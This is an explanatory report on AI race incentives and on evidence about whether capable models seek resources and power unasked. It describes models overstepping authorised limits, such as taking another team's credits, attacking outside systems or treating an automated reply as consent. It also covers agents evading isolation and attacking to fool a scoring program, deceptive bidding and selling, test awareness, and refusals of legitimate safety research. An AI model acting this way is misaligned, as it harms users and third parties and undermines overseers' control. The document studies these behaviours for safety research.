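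Anthropic has said that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. The company also delayed one recent model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, while it strengthened security. Such a delay sets a company back more than a late release does, because staff have no new model to use in the meantime.

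### Liability, regulation and agreements

In the race model, outside rules can change which choices benefit a team. An example is the earlier case of two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, assuming both teams know these values.

| Change to the race | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None, with full enmity (e = 1) | 0.3 | 70% |
| Enmity falls by half (e = 0.5) | 0.6 | 40% |
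| A disaster costs the winner as much as success would earn | 0.8 | 20% |
| The law requires safety of at least 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Armstrong and colleagues derive the formula for the first two rows. The last two rows extend their model to liability and regulation. With liability, the weaker team could beat a leader whose safety is 0.8 only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. It would then be about as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1, so it would expect to gain nothing. With a legal minimum of 0.5, the weaker team can score at most 0.1, so the leader can stay ahead with safety just below 0.8. The minimum therefore makes the leader safer than the law requires, because it no longer has to match a reckless rival.

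Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it could pay for a great deal of damage, but its owners would lose nothing more for any harm beyond the company's value. Courts would also have to establish which company's model caused the harm. For smaller accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, liability could do much more to make developers careful.

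A legal minimum for safety requires a regulator who can measure safety, and measuring it is becoming harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The companies' own frameworks avoid some of this difficulty because their staff can watch how a model behaves every day. But these frameworks are much easier to change than a law. Anthropic, for example, weakened its pledge to pause without needing anyone else's permission.

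A national law would also not apply to foreign rivals. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. An American rule that added three months of testing before each release would probably keep American companies ahead. These delays would not add up if developers kept working on the next model during the tests, but pauses in training do, and several long ones could erase the lead.

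Open models limit what one developer can achieve by holding a model back. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If that gap holds, a company that withholds a dangerous ability may gain only a few months before people can download something similar. That time can still be worthwhile if others use it well, as Anthropic's partners seem to have done with Mythos.

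Agreements between developers could lower enmity and let them all slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that it would make sense to pace development. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to such a limit. To trust an agreement, each developer would need to know roughly what the others were building, including the models they had not released. In the race model, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous if the agreement breaks down. Keeping capabilities secret avoids this problem, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to reach an agreement.

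Any rule or agreement also has to specify whether it covers training, internal use or release. If it covers only release, a developer can obey it and still use its strongest model to build the next one. The developer might even do this more, because it could no longer earn money by selling the model. A rule that applied from training or internal use onward would avoid this, but inspectors would need access to models that companies now show to almost nobody.

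## 2021 to 2026: whether more capable models acquire resources and power

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A company can keep one such model off the market, but a tendency that grew with every gain in capability would be much harder to contain, because customers who paid for more capable models would also spread that tendency. The argument from competition predicts that the tendency to acquire resources grows in this way, but the evidence is easy to misread.

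Researchers have to distinguish whether a model can obtain money or access, whether it does so when told to, and whether it does so unasked. Only the last shows a propensity, so a test of propensity has to leave the choice to the model.

### Acquiring resources on request

Models have become much better at gaining access to computer systems when told to. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled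 the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Because the models were instructed to gain control, their success doesn't show whether they would seek it unprompted.

Simulated businesses test whether more capable models make more money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs had models run an imaginary vending machine, starting with $500. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule. In a revised version in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was following instructions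 when it pursued money. But nobody had specifically asked it to use some of its methods, such as misleading suppliers.

### Why almost any goal might favour resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument for expecting models to acquire resources without being asked. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't play chess when switched off. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy computing power. Omohundro concluded that systems with very different goals would protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom later named this the instrumental convergence thesis.

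Resources also cost something to acquire. Suppose that finishing a task is worth V to a model, which expects to succeed with probability q. Extra resources would raise that probability to r, at a cost of c, which can include the risk of getting caught and any aversion to breaking rules that the model learned in training. Acquiring the resources pays only if

(r − q)V > c

A model with a 95 percent chance of finishing an expense report can gain at most 5 percent of V from any amount of extra access. If the task is impossible by legitimate means and unauthorised access would give the model a 50 percent chance, it gains half of V. Omohundro's reasoning therefore predicts that models will acquire resources without being asked mainly when legitimate means fail. A more capable model can do more with extra resources (a higher r) but needs them less often (a higher q), so the reasoning doesn't predict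 that this behaviour will rise steadily with capability.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which reached its final form in 2021. A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
start
 ├── left ──── A
 └── right ─── hallway
                ├── B
                └── C
```

Suppose that only the end point matters, and that A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different reward function. A is worth the most in two of them, and B or C in the other four, so going right is best for two thirds of these reward functions, even though the hallway itself is worth nothing. With 99 end points on the right and one on the left, going right would be best for 99 percent of them.

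The theorem uses "most" in a similar sense. For any reward function, of all the ways to rearrange its values among the outcomes, at least as many favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the other choice. Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If each end point is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best of n end points is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Going left is then worth 1/2 and reaching the hallway 2/3.

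The result holds in larger environments roughly when one choice can lead to every outcome the other can, and to more. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive for at least one more step is optimal under most reward functions.

However, developers don't draw reward functions at random. A developer who wants the agent to reach A will reward A, and the theorem gives no probability that she will choose something else. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, which no language model does. Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removed this assumption and covers a wide range of decision procedures that a designer can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings. But its conclusion is still about most settings, which may not include the ones developers use.

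Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. A language model may instead have learned habits that earned reward in training, such as stopping when told to. Power in the theorem also means having options, and an agent can keep options available without taking anything from anyone. The theorem is still a fair warning to developers who can't specify exactly what they want. Only experiments can show whether developers' real specification mistakes lead to power-seeking.

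### From stated desires to actions

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran some of the first large experiments on this question for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used a language model to write thousands of multiple-choice questions, including some about wanting resources or avoiding shutdown, and gave the questions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

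These models only answered questions and had nothing to acquire. The larger ones were also more likely to repeat the user's opinions, so they may simply have been better at giving the answer a text seemed to call for. There are many stories about power-hungry AI for a model to imitate.

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues studied actions instead. Their MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 text adventure games, with labels that mark when a character causes harm or gains power. Agents trained to collect points tended to behave less ethically. Prompting language models to act morally reduced the harm, but they usually scored somewhat fewer points. Some agents both scored higher and behaved more ethically, so the trade-off was not fixed. The trade-off also partly reflects the taste of the games' writers, since fiction often rewards ambition.

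*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as o1, with models trained mainly on people's preferences, and found instrumental goals more often in the first group. One model told to make money tried to copy itself. This is worrying because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, also describe the test as mixing what models can do with what they choose to do. They point out that an alarming result about models resisting shutdown depended heavily on ambiguous instructions.

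### Dull jobs with a tempting shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* tests models on routine office work instead of dramatic stories. In one job, a cloud service will slow down unless a team covers a gap in its budget. The model can reduce usage, request an extension, or take the shortcut of using another team's credits, which requires approval from the finance department. In other jobs, the shortcut is to use somebody else's computing account or disable a shutdown control. A program checks the final state of the simulated office, so the score doesn't rely on the model's account of its reasons. Ten models did seven jobs under eight conditions, three times each, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent).

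Blocking the legitimate route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, as expected from the inequality when q falls to zero. Stressing that success was critical had no effect. Usefulness also mattered, since models used a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the job. GLM-5.1 tried safe measures that left the budget 500 credits short, then took the missing credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

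The more capable models did not take more shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3 percent of runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models in the group, took none. Each had only 168 runs, so their true rates could still be almost 2 percent, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave each of them 400 tasks. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as hoarding resources or granting itself extra permissions. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge caught it every time. For five of the models, the study also reports how many tasks they completed:

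| Model | Tasks completed | Power-seeking, after correction | Approximate cases in 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 to 81% | 1.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 to 75% | 1.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 to 44% | 0.8% | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31 to 43% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 to 38% | 0.3% | 1 |

The models that completed more tasks also sought power slightly more often, but a difference of three or four cases could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the 40 confirmed cases, and confusion seems to explain many of those. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, so it guessed what they involved and started on them before anyone had assigned them.

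Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected 60 to 70 percent of genuine security alerts with orders to stop, because it mistook them for attempts to trick it. This apparent resistance would be dangerous in an emergency, but it isn't evidence of power-seeking.

Persistence may matter more than capability. The judge found power-seeking in 8.7 percent of the tasks on which a model spent 16 to 20 turns, and in 1.0 percent of those on which it spent five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. It never sought power, but it completed fewer than half of its tasks, so a customer who wanted finished work would have chosen a more persistent model.

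### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

As of December 2025, AISI had seen no harmful spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly (*AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the research.

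In September 2026, AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated security test, it counted how often the model completed an attack on outside software that was not part of the assignment. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the local systems were in scope.

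These rates rise with capability, but they count only completed attacks, and completing an attack takes skill. Suppose Astra and Sol both start an attack in 30 percent of runs. If Astra succeeds 97 percent of the time and Sol 21 percent, Astra will complete an attack in about 29 percent of runs and Sol in about 6 percent, even though they are equally likely to start one. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because AISI also found that Astra took various other unsanctioned actions more often than the older models did.

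Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. But an agent that treats a vague reply as consent is hard to supervise, particularly if its owner no longer reads every message.

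OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. Prompted by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its scope when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials, which can serve many purposes.

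Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at stages ranging from the early training data to the scoring of later reinforcement learning. Training can teach a model to respect limits in situations like the ones its developer has in mind, while the model still breaks them elsewhere. If that happened here, OpenAI's test shows that a developer can correct a known problem, but AISI's shows that the correction didn't carry over to every other setting. It is also possible that AISI's simulation was less realistic and that Astra treated it as a game.

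### What the agents wanted in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's first explanation, as reported by The Decoder, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

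METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had got them. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

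Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the same inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and notes that some agents had other reasons to join, such as obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

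This is the clearest known case of AI agents acquiring access that nobody had offered them. It fits Omohundro's reasoning, because a blocked task gave many agents the same reason to obtain the same means. But most of the activity was aimed at getting a passing score, and METR found no need to assume that the agents wanted power for a larger purpose. Its inquiry was limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

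Anthropic's incidents are more ambiguous, because in each one testers had asked Claude to hack and had wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic, Claude gained access to real organisations' systems in four cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Its behaviour would have been less alarming if it had been in a simulation. Anthropic searched its records for other cases and found none as serious, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out.

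AISI had a similar problem in its own tests that month. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet over 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistent pursuit of their objective, which was to solve the challenge.

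AISI's instructions may have encouraged the agents' behavior. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes a line from AISI's prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

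### Role-play and awareness of being tested

A hacking test asks a model to play an attacker, so the model may think breaking rules is part of the exercise. If it believes its surroundings are fake, it may also think its actions harm nobody. Either belief would make tests overstate how often the model breaks rules in ordinary work. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra, and is unsure how far Mythos realised it was dealing with real people.

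A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in such a test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Some of the difference between two models' records could therefore come from how often they notice the test. The office jobs in *Instrumental Choices* seem to have mostly avoided this problem. The researchers found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, though they could not detect awareness that a model did not express.

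Testers also often switch off the safeguards in the version customers use. This makes sense for measuring what a model is inclined to do, but it exaggerates what the product could do without being blocked. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block the kind of attack AISI saw. AISI warns that monitoring and isolation may become less reliable as models get better at evading them.

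### Does the tendency rise with capability?

Models' ability to acquire resources has clearly risen with their general capability, but it is much less clear whether they also do so more often unasked. In AISI's simulated attacks, the rate rose from one OpenAI model to the next, but in OpenAI's own tests it fell. Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro behaved almost identically, and two of the strongest models tested in the office jobs took no shortcuts. Models of similar strength would probably differ less if the tendency came automatically with capability. Training and user instructions seem to matter at least as much as capability.

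The link with persistence is more consistent. Unrequested actions were more common on tasks where a model kept trying for longer, and a highly persistent model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. Customers who want long jobs finished have good reason to pay for persistence, so rule-breaking could spread as a correlated response even if nobody wants it. But the link can be weakened. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of their jobs on the two Gemini models with the legitimate route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added an official way to report the obstacle, this fell to 4 of 18. Developers could reward such reports in training, and most customers would probably prefer them to a faked success.

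A falling rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, a million tasks would produce about 1,350 serious flags with Sol and 630 with Astra. If customers gave Astra three times as many tasks because it was more capable, its total would be about 40 percent higher than Sol's. More capable models also get harder jobs, where legitimate methods are more likely to fail.

There is little evidence yet that models build up resources for unspecified later goals, the part of instrumental convergence that worries people most. But most of these tests end with the task, within hours, so a model has little reason to save anything for later. An agent that ran a company for years would have more reason to. *Vending-Bench* comes closest to that situation, but the model is instructed to make money, so the test can't show whether it would accumulate resources without being told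 to.

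## 2024 to 2026: experiments that put language models under competition

Companies rarely publish the records needed to distinguish selection from redesign, but researchers can keep such records in a simulated market. Between 2024 and 2026, five groups put language models under some form of competition. In three of the experiments, the models became less accurate or less honest when that gave them an advantage. Only one experiment measured planning, and none tested whether competition favours systems that gather resources without being told to.

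### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions, a short text that the model reads before the problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote.

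An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out and was replaced. Claude wrote the replacement's instructions by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule or their results, so none of them could work out how to win. Claude didn't know the rule either when it rewrote the instructions.

The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

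| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At first, the average agent lost money in both markets. In the first, where its accuracy was 37 percent, it earned 100 units a round but paid 315 in fines, for a loss of 215. In the second, where it used 309 tokens per answer, it lost 209 units a round. In both markets it went bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, an agent needed 80 percent accuracy in the first market and no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. Instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" therefore spread in the first market, while ones such as "You are a silent calculator" spread in the second.

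Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though it had no price there, because selection favored short answers and Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was almost as high (0.78) among agents under no selection, so the link comes from the model, not the market. The result shows that competition can make AI systems less capable if customers pay for something other than accuracy.

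Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as one set of conditions that is enough for AI agents to evolve, not as a realistic market. They used a single model and a simple task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents could not communicate, trade or set prices. The two markets also differed in two ways at once, since only one had fines and only the other had token charges.

### How much of the change was selection?

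Claude might change the instructions in a particular direction whenever it rewrites them, regardless of what the market rewards. The neutral condition in the table's last row tests for this. In each round, two agents chosen at random dropped out, and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out that Claude tends to add advice about careful work. Such a tendency belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

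The market with fines finished 27 points above the neutral condition, but selection probably explains more than 27 points of its 57-point rise, because rewriting had fewer chances to act there. That market had about 19 new agents per run, compared with 48 in the neutral condition. In the market that charged for tokens, selection apparently overcame the drift towards careful work, and accuracy finished 57 points below the neutral condition. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

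### Selection for wealth and generosity

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had earlier tested whether agents that compete for wealth learn to share it. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how many units to give the other, who received twice that amount. All the agents would get richer if they all gave, but each could gain in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, so a reputation for generosity could bring an agent larger donations later.

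After 12 rounds the richest six agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these knew that the richest half would survive, and their instructions were to end up with as much as possible.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, and much richer, in three of five runs. Those three runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 percent, and the other two with 44 and 47 percent. Small differences at the start may therefore decide the outcome, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Populations of GPT-4o became poorer in all five runs, and the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied.

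The survival rule was the same for all three models, so it can't explain why they differed. Part of the difference may come from how each model revises a strategy. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to measure this tendency, so Pilgrim and colleagues added one.

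In this experiment, selection for wealth sometimes produced generosity, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AI. The result depended on agents being able to see how others had behaved, and it may also have depended on all the agents in a population using the same model. The experiment did not test mixed groups, and a group of generous Claude agents might do worse if some of its members used a model that gave little.

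### Training on an audience's approval

Competition can change a model's parameters as well as its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

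El and Zou had a model write two versions of each item. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, each based on a short biography, who chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The competition during training was therefore between two drafts by the same model rather than rival products.

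GPT-4o checked the finished texts for problems. It flagged sales pitches that seemed to involve an unfair or deceptive business practice. It flagged campaign statements and social media posts for disinformation if they included any figure that was not in the source. It also checked for populist phrases such as "take back" and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The researchers labelled 20 texts by hand for each check. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for every check except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

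The second training method had these effects on 1,024 new items in each setting:

| Setting | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Deceptive pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist phrases | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
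| Social media | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the increases are tiny. The paper's abstract reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. A post can count as disinformation because of a small inaccuracy. In one example, a trained model put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. The abstract's 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand, which could easily be due to chance.

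The abstract also combines results from different models and methods. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside the 14 percent rise in deception, but the gain came from the first training method and the rise from the second. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more approval. Populist phrases increased by an average of 19 percent and deceptive pitches by 18 percent. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 percent. The side effects of training on approval therefore seem to depend a good deal on the audience.

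Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. They saw only the two pitches and never received a product, so they had no way to spot an invented detail. In one pitch, for example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than simulated ones and penalise invented claims. Training on people's preferences can also reduce invention, as it did for InstructGPT.

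### Bidders that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid for contracts, learned the result and then rewrote their own instructions. Each of the 50 contracts had two bidders, and honest bidders could have trouble winning. In one example, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but would need 21 days. The other could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders told it. GPT-4o also counted the lies by comparing each statement with the bidder's true abilities.

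The study tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before any rewriting, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, they lied at least once in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. After one rewrite, the share of their statements that contained a lie rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, and their win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent.

The win rates are hard to interpret. Neither bidder won more than 12 percent of the first contests, although the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. It is unclear what happened in the contests that neither bidder won.

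Ying and colleagues also advised some agents to win without lying. With this advice, Gemini won every contract in a smaller test, and about 40 percent of its statements contained lies, roughly half the share without the advice. But by the study's own count, it told more lies per session, concentrated in fewer statements. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well an honest bidder would do.

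The paper concludes that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a population using it can keep out small numbers of newcomers that behave differently. Testing this would require a population and many generations, but in this experiment each agent revised its instructions only once, after a single session, and no agent replaced another. The experiment does show that a model can become more deceptive when it tries to learn from a loss.

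The client also never found out that a bidder had lied, while a real client would notice if a shop promised for the 14th day arrived on the 21st. Suppose a bidder competes for one contract a month and wins 20 percent of them (2.4 a year) if it is honest, or 45 percent (5.4 a year) if it lies. If the first client it deceives warns all the others, it wins only that one contract. In this example, lying wins more contracts over a year only if clients don't share what they learn.

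### Which skills won work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labour market in which each agent spent each round either bidding for jobs or training to improve a hidden skill. A platform awarded the jobs based on price and public reputation, which rose or fell with the quality of the agent's work. In the main experiments, the simulation drew that quality at random, with better odds for more skilled agents, instead of having the agents do the jobs.

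Eight language models competed over 100 rounds, and another model scored their written reasoning for planning, awareness of rivals and assessment of their own abilities. After controlling for differences between the models, all three scores correlated with earnings, at 0.70, 0.64 and 0.74 respectively. This doesn't prove that planning caused the success, since an agent that is already winning may find it easier to write a coherent plan.

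Chiu and colleagues therefore changed the instructions and kept the model, GPT-5, the same. Agents prompted to use all three kinds of reasoning won 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for agents told only to think step by step. In another test, eight versions of the agent competed, each with a different combination of the three prompts. The four versions with the planning prompt took 56 percent of the market, and the other four took 44 percent. Tips about how the market worked explained some of the advantage, but agents prompted to reason in these ways without the tips still did better than those told only to think step by step.

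This is the best evidence in the five experiments that planning gives an agent a competitive advantage. But no agent went out of business or was copied, so planning could not spread. If each version had been copied in proportion to its market share, the planners would have grown from 50 to 56 percent of all agents in one generation. If their advantage had stayed constant, they would have reached about 90 percent in ten generations, but it might have shrunk as more of their rivals planned.

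Income also became concentrated without any agent planning for it. Chiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents that acted at random, and measured income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 1 if one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. An agent with a good reputation could take several jobs at once, and with only one type of job it could dominate the market. A few AI systems could therefore end up with most of a market's income even if none of them was disposed to acquire resources.

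### What customers and developers would change

The five experiments differ in what could change and in what counted as success:

| Experiment | What changed | What decided success | Planning | Resource acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Instructions, copied from profitable agents | A fixed payment rule | Not measured | Not measured; agents didn't know they had a balance |
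| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, learned from survivors | Wealth at the end of the game | Not measured | Measured, but agents were following instructions |
| El and Zou | The model's parameters | A simulated audience | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ying and colleagues | The agent's own instructions | A simulated client | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chiu and colleagues | Instructions, set by the researchers | Price and reputation | Measured | Earnings measured, but earning was the aim of the game |

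These experiments therefore provide no further evidence that a disposition to acquire resources comes with capability. They are more useful for judging whether competition rewards other traits that customers don't want, which depends on how often customers check what they buy.

Imagine an arithmetic market that charges for tokens and also fines agents for the mistakes customers find. The average agent from the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the average agent from the market with token charges, but it was wrong on 6 percent of problems instead of 90 percent. If customers check a share c of the answers and the fine is 500 units, the careful agent does better when

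0.84 × 500 × c > 283

so customers have to check at least 67 percent of answers. If the fine were ten times as large, checking 7 percent would be enough. Real customers are in a good position where mistakes are costly and easy to find, as when a program crashes. They are in a worse one with advice or advertising, where a false claim may never come to light. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems face some limit or charge on tokens, so pressure towards short answers is realistic, and that many tasks go unchecked.

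Customers can also pay by results. When Chiu and colleagues replaced a flat fee with payment for quality, clients' average benefit roughly doubled, and agents generally spent more time on training. Checking could become harder if customers delegate purchases to AI assistants. El and Zou point out that sellers would then train their models to appeal to those assistants, and a simulated audience would be close to the real one.

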